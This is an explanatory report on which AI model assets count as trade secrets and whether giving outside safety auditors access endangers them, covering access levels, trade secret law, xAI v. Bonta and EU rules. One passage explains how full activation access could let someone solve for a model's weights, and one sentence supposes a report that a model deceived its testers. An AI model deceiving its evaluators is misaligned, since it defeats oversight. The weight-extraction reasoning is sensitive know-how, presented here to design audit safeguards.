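# Which AI model assets are commercially sensitive, and whether audit access threatens them

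## The assets, the levels of access and the dispute

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have begun to let outside organisations examine the models and their development. These auditors, or evaluators, include small research groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and check whether a company's safety measures work as claimed. How much they can find out depends on how much the company shows them. Developers often resist showing more, arguing that it would expose trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because rivals do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret.

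In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

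Whether that fear is reasonable depends largely on which secret is at stake. A frontier model consists of at least six assets, and a rival who obtained one would usually still lack others.

### What a rival could do with each asset

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are the asset closest to a finished product. A rival that copied the files would avoid the expense of training. It could run the model, study it, or fine-tune it (train it further for its own purposes). It would still need software to run the model and many chips to serve it to customers at scale. The software is probably the smaller obstacle, since the shapes of the arrays in the files reveal much of the model's design. The rival would not learn how to make the next model, so stolen weights lose value as newer models come out.

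Architecture means the design of the network: its layers, their width, its attention scheme (how the model relates each piece of a text to the others) and how many of its parts are active at once. A rival with only the architecture would still need data, a training recipe and a great deal of computing to produce a working model. But a competitor can use the dimensions to estimate the number of weights, and from that what each answer costs the developer to produce and how far the developer could cut its prices. A plain transformer, the standard design for language models, has roughly 12Ld² weights, where L is the number of layers and d is their width. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, had 96 layers of width 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion weights, compared with an actual 175 billion. Designs in which only some parts are active at once need a longer formula.

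Training data is the text, code, images and practice tasks from which the model learns. A rival with chips and a working recipe could train on a copied dataset immediately, without paying to collect and clean it. Much of the data comes from the public web, and every large developer already has some version of that. The data worth stealing is what a developer has paid for or made itself, such as licensed archives or hard problems with reliable solutions.

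The training recipe is the know-how behind a model. It consists of the data mixture, the order of the training stages, the settings, the methods of reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks) and the record of what failed. It is worth little without chips, data and experienced staff, but to a company that has all three it may be worth more than anything else on the list, because it replaces experiments the company would otherwise have to run. It is also easy to pass on. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte of storage, while one sentence is enough to reveal that a method stopped helping beyond a certain model size, and it is hard to prove later where the listener got it.

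Infrastructure is the chips, data centres and software with which a company trains and serves its models. Seeing the hardware doesn't let anyone take it, but the software can leak, and would cut costs for a rival with similar hardware. Facts about the infrastructure can leak too, such as how many chips a company has and how many it has set aside for its next model. These facts help a competitor guess what the company will release and when, though they don't help it build anything.

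The last asset is the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Most developers hide it from customers. A rival could use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning text is useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result. The rival would need a reasonably capable model of its own to train, and enough reasoning text on problems hard enough to make imitation worthwhile.

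Each asset is worth more to someone who already has the others, so the likely recipient of a leak matters as much as which asset leaks. A close competitor with plenty of chips and a slightly worse model would want the training recipe, while a group that could never train a frontier model would gain far more from the weights.

### What auditors can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access into kinds, taking most of the names from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs, much as a customer can. Even with black-box access, an auditor may get more than a customer does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

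Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as logits or some of the activations. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it turns them into probabilities. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model and use its weights, activations and gradients. Gradients show how a small change in each weight would change the result. Outside-the-box information includes documents, code, data and staff knowledge about how a company built, tested and deployed the model. An auditor can have a lot of this information but only black-box access to the model, or white-box access but little of this information.

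Without further safeguards, the assets within reach of a determined auditor would be roughly these:

| Asset | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | A small part at most | Usable; open to copying only if the auditor can reach the files | No |
| Architecture | Hints | In part | Mostly | Yes |
| Training data | Fragments the model repeats | Fragments | Fragments | Yes |
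| Training recipe | Hardly | Hardly | Some traces | Yes |
| Infrastructure | Hints from response speed | Hints | Hints | Yes |
| Raw chain of thought | If the developer shows it | If the developer shows it | Yes | If it includes logs of the model's work |

A developer can give an auditor white-box access without handing over the model's weights. The developer keeps the files on its own machines, and the auditor sends instructions to run an input, return activations or fine-tune the model on particular examples. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters (another word for the weights). Although they class it as a very light shade of grey, it supports all ten kinds of test they list that use the model itself, from plain test questions to fine-tuning. In their comparison, only copying the parameters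 requires unrestricted access.

The developer does have to limit what the interface returns. A layer multiplies a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W to get a new list, y = Wx. If x has n entries, someone with n linearly independent examples of x and the matching y for each could solve for W. Many of GPT-3's matrices take in 12,288 numbers, so the activations from a text of about 9,000 words would in principle be enough to solve for one of them. An auditor who receives every activation in full could therefore rebuild the weights matrix by matrix, but one who receives only summaries or a small quota of activations would be far from able to do so.

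In 2026, however, the auditors' boldest requests concerned the right-hand column of the table. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's offices and systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, in which evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to staff directly. An evaluator could do all of that without access to the weights and would still learn much of the recipe.

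### The developers' objection and the auditors' answer

The objection to deeper access is easiest to judge as three separate claims, and each has a serious version.

One concern is that evaluators could leak secrets. Each additional person or computer with access is another way for a secret to get out, and a leak can't be undone. Evaluation groups are also much smaller than the companies they examine, so they have less to spend on security and couldn't pay for the damage if a leak cost a developer billions. Attackers have already targeted one such group. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models in March. In May, they had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident, but it called both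 near-misses.

Another claim is that evaluators who serve several companies could carry know-how between them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) on the whole favour more access, but in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* they accept that such evaluators could pass on tacit knowledge inadvertently. For example, an evaluator who has watched a method fail at one company may reveal this at the next just through the questions they ask. METR's exercise in early 2026 covered four direct competitors at once. Reuters found that the remedies under discussion that autumn included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

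The remaining claim is that publishing an evaluator's findings could help rivals, even if evaluators never leaked anything. Sometimes the facts that show how risky a model is are also ones a rival would like to know. For example, an evaluator needs to know how much a company's AI speeds up its own research to judge whether development is getting out of hand, and a competitor would want to know the same thing to see how far behind it is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as its example of what the company can't share publicly for commercial reasons.

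The auditors answer that shallow access misses much of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many dangers depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For instance, they depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The paper also argues that some of the worst dangers could arise during internal use, long before release. Auditors could not settle such things by questioning the finished model. Casper and colleagues make a similar case for white-box testing.

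The auditors point to their own precautions against leaks. In February, METR (2026) described how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes. New staff practise not giving things away under mock questioning. METR's list of easy slips includes confirming that it does *not* have access to something, since a listener can work out the rest by elimination. The account is detailed and fairly convincing about accidents, but less convincing about researchers carrying know-how from one developer to another. Keeping projects apart limits what each researcher learns, but METR describes no rule against the same researcher working on one developer's model and then a competitor's a few months later. Its SOC 2 Type I security certificate covers the design of its controls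 at one moment, not how well they work over time.

Auditors ask for different degrees of control over what they publish. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for "full editorial control". METR accepted less for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. These terms protect secrets and still let readers judge how much to discount the findings, unless the developer redacts so much that little of the review is left.

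### Commercial secrecy and security

Developers also refuse access on security grounds, because what they reveal could help a thief or an attacker. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warns that outside access can endanger both a company's trade secrets and its controls against misuse. People on both sides of the dispute confuse the security concern with the competitive one.

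Asking who would gain from a leak helps separate commercial risks from security risks. Details of a safety filter, the separate program that blocks requests for help with, say, a biological weapon, would be much more useful to someone trying to get past it than to a competitor. The size of next year's chip order would mainly help a competitor. Leaked weights carry both risks, because a competitor could profit from them and a criminal group or hostile state could run the model with its safeguards removed. The security objection to sharing weights would hold even if the developer had no competitors. The security company Irregular describes a report by the research institute RAND that sets out five levels of protection for weights, the top two of which are meant to withstand highly sophisticated attackers, including states.

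Commercial and security risks also call for different remedies. To limit commercial loss, a developer can ask an evaluator to sign a confidentiality agreement, avoid working with competitors for a time and let the developer redact the report. Such agreements don't stop a spy from breaking into the evaluator's laptop, so security calls for vetted staff, locked-down machines or secure rooms. Security can also be a reason to give auditors more access. In comments to NTIA, the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, argued that auditors who want to know what a thief could do with a stolen model need to be able to simulate the thief's level of access.

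### What the evidence has to settle

For each asset, whether the objection holds depends on four questions. Is the asset valuable to the kind of rival that might receive it? Is it still secret, or has the developer published it or have customers worked it out? Does audit access add to the asset's existing exposure? Can safeguards reduce that added exposure without undermining the audit? Courts consider questions similar to the first two when deciding whether a trade secret exists.

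The exposure an audit adds depends on how many people can already see the asset, which is easy to overlook if the asset is imagined as a secret nobody can see. Suppose a thousand employees, any of whom might take a job elsewhere, can already read a document, and a dozen evaluators join them. The number of readers rises by 1.2 percent. The risk may rise by more than that if the evaluators' computers are easier to break into or their next assignment is at a competitor, and by less if they can read the document only in a supervised room.

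Companies also have motives for refusing access that are unrelated to secrecy or security. Safeguards for auditors take staff time, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and an audit can embarrass a company by making a model's bad behaviour public. Some companies have denied that deeper access is useful. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. When a company cites trade secrets and the answers to the four questions give that reason little support, the reason is at least partly a pretext.

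## What trade secret law protects and how courts test the claims

Unlike a patent, a trade secret does not require government examination. A company keeps information to itself and calls it a secret, and a court decides whether it qualifies only if the question comes up in a lawsuit. In the United States, the court would usually apply the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act or a very similar state law.

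### The legal test

A trade secret must actually be secret. People who could profit from the information must not generally know it, and under the federal statute they must not be able to find it out easily by proper means, such as discovering it independently or working it out from a product on sale. If a rival can readily deduce part of a model's design from its answers, that part makes a poor trade secret, even if the developer has never disclosed it.

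The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, though courts don't expect perfect security. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, describes measures a developer would typically cite. All xAI employees sign confidentiality terms. They can open only the datasets their role requires, and their access ends when the project no longer needs it. The company also runs exercises that simulate security breaches.

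Finally, the information must be valuable because others don't have it. Harm from publication is not enough. A report that a model deceived its testers might drive away the developer's customers, but they would leave because of what they learned about the product, and a rival could do little with the report except publicize it. The developer would have a weak trade secret claim over that finding but a much stronger one over the method used to produce the model.

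Weights pass this test easily as long as the developer keeps the files to itself rather than offering them for download. Selling the model's answers doesn't disclose the weights. Details of infrastructure can pass too. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. The number of chips a developer owns may also qualify if it has never announced the figure, but the existence of a data centre visible from a public road does not.

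The transformer architecture is public knowledge, but the exact dimensions of an unpublished model can be secret until rivals can work them out. Raw chains of thought are harder to classify. A rival learns almost nothing from one, so the value lies in having a great many. A developer that showed them to every paying customer without asking for confidentiality would have trouble claiming they were secret.

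Whether training data can be a trade secret depends on what the developer wants to protect. A copy of a public website isn't secret, but a licensed archive or a privately written set of problems can be. A selection of data can qualify even when every item in it is public. xAI cites a 2006 ruling by a federal court in California that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. The claim is less direct for facts about the data, such as its sources and size.

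The training recipe, including the record of what failed, fits the definition of a trade secret well. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives as an example of protected information the results of long and expensive research that proves a process will not work. But it is difficult to separate the company's secrets from the general skill its engineers take with them when they leave. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for the second time, partly because asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

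### Why most claims go untested

The definition extends well beyond the six assets. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that it could cover research ideas, business strategies and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model). It could even cover the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a particular capability. A company that learns a rival has made an approach work can move its own researchers onto it. But the existence of a dangerous capability is also the main thing a safety auditor is there to find out, and often the main thing the public would want to know.

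Companies can therefore claim many things as trade secrets, and they have little reason not to. As Hattingh explains, it often takes a court case to establish that something is a trade secret, and until then a company does best to treat every arguable secret as a real one. Outsiders can't easily challenge these claims, because a reader who suspects that a redaction is unjustified can't show it without seeing the redacted text, and a competitor has no reason to sue over a paragraph missing from a safety report.

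Hattingh distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. A company may redact something that is arguably a trade secret, but do so for a less respectable reason. Or the secret may be genuine and also essential to understanding the risk. He imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which competitors could copy if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully remove the whole test from its public account, leaving readers unable to judge whether the model had been tested properly. More honesty from the developer would prevent the first problem but not the second.

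### Publishing a secret and showing it in confidence

A company can share a trade secret without losing legal protection, as long as the recipients have a duty to keep it confidential. Employees, contractors, suppliers and prospective investors routinely see secret information on these terms. Publishing the secret ends that protection, because it depends on secrecy.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the leading American case on trade secrets as property, the Supreme Court drew the same line. It wrote that an owner loses the right by disclosing the secret to people who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information", or by making it public. xAI's motion quotes the end of that sentence, that the "property right is extinguished", but omits the condition about confidentiality. This doesn't weaken its argument, because the law it was attacking requires publication.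 An argument against auditors, however, would depend on whether they were obliged to keep the information confidential.

An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement is in much the same legal position as an employee. The developer can show the auditor its training recipe without losing trade secret protection. If the auditor then passes the recipe to a competitor, the developer can sue the auditor for breach of contract and for misappropriation, the legal term for wrongly acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret. If the competitor knew or should have known where the recipe came from, the developer can also sue the competitor and ask the court to forbid it from using the recipe.

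So giving auditors access does not in itself legally destroy a developer's trade secrets. The developer can still reasonably worry that an auditor will break the confidentiality agreement or be hacked, and legal remedies only partly address these risks. A court can order a competitor to stop using a leaked document, but the competitor's engineers may still remember the ideas in it. Damages are worth little if the auditor can't pay them, and a developer may never find out that an auditor has accidentally passed on know-how.

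Trade secret law gives developers a sound reason to insist on written terms, because a company that let outsiders read its research notes without any agreement would weaken its case that it had taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Developers also have a sound reason to treat an auditor's published report differently from the auditor's access, since publishing a secret permanently ends its protection.

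### xAI v. Bonta

The most prominent test so far of an AI developer's trade secret claim against a transparency law concerns publication. California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. It covers systems released since January 2022. The law lists 12 topics, which Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out. They include:

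- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
- the types of data and the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are sometimes enough;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by a computer.

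The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and those built for national defence and available only to the federal government. It does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a brief disclosure that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more, and that the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them were all secret. Competitors who learned the sources would go and acquire whatever they were missing. Those who learned the sizes could see where their own collections fell short, and the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI thought most useful. Forcing it to publish these things, xAI said, would take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.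 It also argued that the law compelled it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to obey.

The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request in an order dated 4 March 2026.

The judge accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" qualify as trade secrets, but xAI had written about the industry in general. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and argued that the differences matter competitively. But it never alleged that its own datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts in that part of the country require a company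 to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from what the field already knows. The judge called xAI's approach "generalized, abstract pleading", as quoted in *USA*, a chapter of a guide for practising lawyers (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026).

The motion supports the criticism. Its example of a valuable hidden source is legal text. It suggests that many developers would think of the courts' own websites, while some might use the legal website Justia or the Government Publishing Office. Both are public, and the motion does not claim that xAI used either. A company can describe a secret precisely in court without making it public, because courts let companies file such descriptions under seal for the judge to read.

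xAI came closer on free speech. The judge thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, meaning roughly what businesses tell customers about their products, which the state can regulate more freely than other speech. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but that fell short of a likelihood. He was less impressed by the complaint of vagueness, since xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own papers without apparent difficulty.

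The ruling doesn't establish that the law is constitutional or that dataset summaries can never be trade secrets. xAI could still win with better evidence, but this is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that if the state accepts those fairly general documents, xAI would have to show why complying would harm it more than it harmed its competitors.

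xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November. The lower court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime, and the duty to publish remains in force. California argued in its brief that xAI hadn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In its written reply xAI contended that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer a question that may trouble California more: where does its power to demand information end?

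Supporters of the law compare the summary to a list of ingredients. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, stresses that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because lists of ingredients can themselves be trade secrets. In 2002, another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients.

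In its motion, xAI objects that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential. A confidentiality agreement with an auditor provides a way to do this. xAI also cites a protective order in a copyright case against OpenAI as evidence that training data is secret. A protective order restricts what people may do with the secrets they see in a lawsuit, so the court treated training data as sensitive while still providing for the other side to examine it.

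### Monsanto and the expectation of secrecy

xAI's property argument rests on *Monsanto*, and the history of that case explains why the wording of today's AI laws could matter for years. To register a pesticide for sale, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on its effects on health and the environment. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute let companies mark such data as trade secrets and promised that the agency would not publish them. Congress then changed the law to allow disclosure.

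The Supreme Court held that publishing data submitted while the promise of secrecy was in force could be a taking of property, because the promise had given Monsanto a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. The Court found no taking for data submitted after the change, because Monsanto had known the new terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell its products. It also found none for data from before 1972, when the statute contained no such promise. The Court left the law standing because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government. Hattingh incorrectly describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

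Hattingh worries that states are now unintentionally making AI developers a similar promise. If a law lets companies redact any trade secret, even one important to public safety, they may come to expect that treatment. They could then challenge a stricter law, or demand payment, by arguing that it upset their expectations. He notes that the court in the cigarette case found a reasonable expectation of secrecy without any explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

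The danger is real but probably narrower than it first appears. Permission to leave something out of this year's report is a weaker assurance than a promise that the government will never publish it. Under *Monsanto*, a state that announces stricter terms in advance also has a much stronger legal position on information that companies develop or submit afterwards. Because AI models are replaced so quickly, the old expectations would soon cover only old models. xAI's strongest point is therefore that it began developing its models in early 2023, before California's legislature had introduced the bill, and the law reaches back to 2022.

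None of this gives developers much of a property argument against confidential inspection. The agency's staff read Monsanto's data throughout to decide whether its pesticides were safe to sell. Monsanto sued over the publication of its data and the use of that data to help competitors register their products.

### Hattingh's remedies and the likely reply

Hattingh wrote about draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan that would have required developers to publish their safety protocols but let them redact trade secrets. He proposes a public interest exception, under which a developer could not withhold a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the information on other grounds, such as national security, and a law could name some assets, such as weights, that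 developers could always withhold.

He would also give the state a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send the attorney general the redacted passages with its reasons. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way of informing the public. Similar arrangements exist for hazardous chemicals, where members of the public can also petition for a challenge. The drafts had weaker checks. All but California's let the attorney general ask to see the unredacted protocol, but none specified what the attorney general could then do about an unjustified redaction.

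xAI's court papers suggest how developers would reply. They would argue that publication mainly helps competitors, who have the expertise to exploit technical details that ordinary readers can't use. They would add that companies invest in research because they expect to keep the results, and that a standard as loose as "reasonably informed" leaves them guessing about what they will have to reveal. Some in the industry go further. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) quotes a trade association's view that regulators must protect trade secrets "at all costs".

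This reply has some force against the public-interest exception, which would sometimes destroy a genuine secret and might oblige the state to compensate its owner. But xAI conceded some ground even there when it complained that California's data law doesn't make developers warn the public of risks or dangers, and contrasted that law with narrower ones that weigh the public's need for disclosure case by case. Hattingh's exception is much closer to the narrower kind. The reply is weak against the procedure for contesting redactions, because the attorney general would read the secret in confidence and competitors would learn nothing unless the developer's claim failed.

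### What the current rules require

California enacted SB 53, its law on safety protocols, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Sokhansanj notes that the law explicitly lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps trade secrets out of the government's public reports. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't give outside auditors a right of access, although the largest developers must disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators.

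New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. It also allows redaction for trade secrets and takes effect in January 2027. Both states thus regulate what developers publish but largely let developers decide what evaluators may see. Federal legislation such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill from July 2026, could still change this.

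The European Union's definition of a trade secret has the same three parts as the American one, but Open Future points out that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive expressly leaves room for laws that require disclosure in the public interest. The EU's AI Act contains one such requirement, a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The official template, published in July 2025, asks for descriptions of the main datasets and, for data scraped from the web, the names of the top 10 percent of internet domains by volume of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The template is much more specific than California's "high-level summary", but it leaves out how the developer weighted or ordered the data, which would reveal more of the training recipe.

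The Act has separate rules for inspection by regulators. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the documents were not enough or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. For these evaluations, the Commission can require access through the model's public interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

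Trade secrecy gives a developer no general right to refuse such a request. Article 78 instead requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code that they obtain in their work. European law thus relies on the distinction in *Monsanto* between the public and inspectors with a duty of confidentiality, who may see information that the public may not.

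The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, extends this approach to private evaluators. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models in most cases. They also agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to activations, gradients and logits where appropriate. Outside evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Commission's powers under Article 92 still apply to it.

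## What companies publish, withhold and pay for

AI developers have rarely had to prove in court what their secrets are worth, but their choices offer some evidence. Economists infer what people value from the choices they make when they must give something up, a method called revealed preference. A developer gives up nothing by calling everything it owns a trade secret, so that claim is weaker evidence than a decision to release its weights but keep its data, or to spend nine times as much on research as on training the models it releases.

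These choices don't always show what is commercially sensitive, because developers also withhold things for reasons unrelated to competition. Training data is the clearest example. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A developer that published its sources could give future plaintiffs evidence, even if its competitors learned nothing.

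Spending is ambiguous evidence too, because people pay for what is scarce, whether or not it is secret. A company may also give away something valuable because it profits elsewhere. Nvidia, for example, has released most of the training data for some of its Nemotron models, but it sells chips and so gains when other companies train their own models. The best evidence comes from choices that these other motives can't easily explain.

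### What developers give away

OpenAI was much less open about GPT-4 than it had been about GPT-3. In its technical report of March 2023, it withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. He also said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data was free of pirated material.

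In the same report, OpenAI said it planned to show further technical details to outside parties, even though it had stopped publishing them. These parties could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Other companies let anyone download their weights, and most of them publish much more. In its December 2024 report on its V3 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the number of weights (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing used (2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour). A month later it described how it had used reinforcement learning to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It also described two failed approaches, one that scored each step of the reasoning and one that searched a tree of possible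 steps. It did not release the training data for either model.

OpenAI made a similar choice when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It published the weights and architecture and left the raw chain of thought visible, but even while giving the models away, it withheld the training data and most of the training recipe. These models were weaker than OpenAI's best products, so their release doesn't show that the company cares little about its best weights.

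Practice varies, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Asset | Open-weight developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Release | Withhold |
| Architecture | Publish | Withhold, or describe in general terms |
| Training data | Describe in outline, rarely release | Describe in outline |
| Training recipe | Often describe the main methods, seldom every setting or failure | Describe in general terms |
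| Infrastructure | Often give the type of chip and the hours used | Announce large purchases, seldom what one model used |
| Raw chain of thought | Visible to anyone who runs the model | Usually hide or summarise |

Apart from Nvidia, the developers that publish the data behind their models are mainly non-profits such as Ai2, a research institute in Seattle that also publishes its models' code. Data is usually the last thing businesses give away, because it is either valuable or a legal liability.

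The way companies treat licensed data helps to show whether they keep their sources secret because of lawsuits or competitors. OpenAI has announced its licences with publishers such as News Corp and Axel Springer in press releases. If the names of its sources were its main secret, the ones it pays for would be among the first it would hide. Publishers may insist on an announcement, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But a company that names the sources it has paid for and keeps quiet about the ones it has scraped is probably worried more about lawsuits than about competitors. Developers also hide the practice problems they commission from contractors. This is better evidence of commercial value, because developers own those problems outright and copyright can't explain the secrecy.

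Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. About a third of their original criteria covered how a company builds its models, including data, labour and computing, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall reflects new criteria and newly added companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, but some long-standing participants had also become less open. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late.

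The industry was most opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and how the models affect the economy. A wish to protect training recipes would explain the secrecy about data and compute, but it explains the secrecy about usage and economic effects less well. Usage figures might help a competitor decide which products to build, but they wouldn't help it build a better model.

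Competition also doesn't explain why similar companies disclose such different amounts. Six companies appear in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Among them, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose to the top two. OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions even though they sell similar products to similar customers. The index concludes that disclosure mostly reflects how much a company prioritizes transparency. But a company can rank high overall by scoring well on its policies while revealing little about its data.

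Developers seem most willing to publish research that rivals can't profit from. At an event in March 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had no commercial value for about its first four years, and that the company published all of it as a public good (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He offered this as proof of the company's principles, and it may be, but it also means that Anthropic gave up little commercially by publishing.

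### What research spending implies about the recipe

The final training run produces the model a company releases. Before it, the company tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that final runs took only 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

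For comparison, Denain and Wu used two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated that final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent over a year and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. To estimate the cost of a run, they divided the number of calculations by the speed the chips actually achieve to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of about $1.50 to $3 an hour. The results are rough, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain.

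If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answers could match the result for much less. A company that stole OpenAI's weights in 2024 would have saved the roughly $500 million spent on final training runs. A company that obtained OpenAI's research records might have saved some of the other $4.5 billion. It wouldn't have saved all of it, because some of that money produced data rather than knowledge, and some went on ideas that would be useless to a company with different chips or plans.

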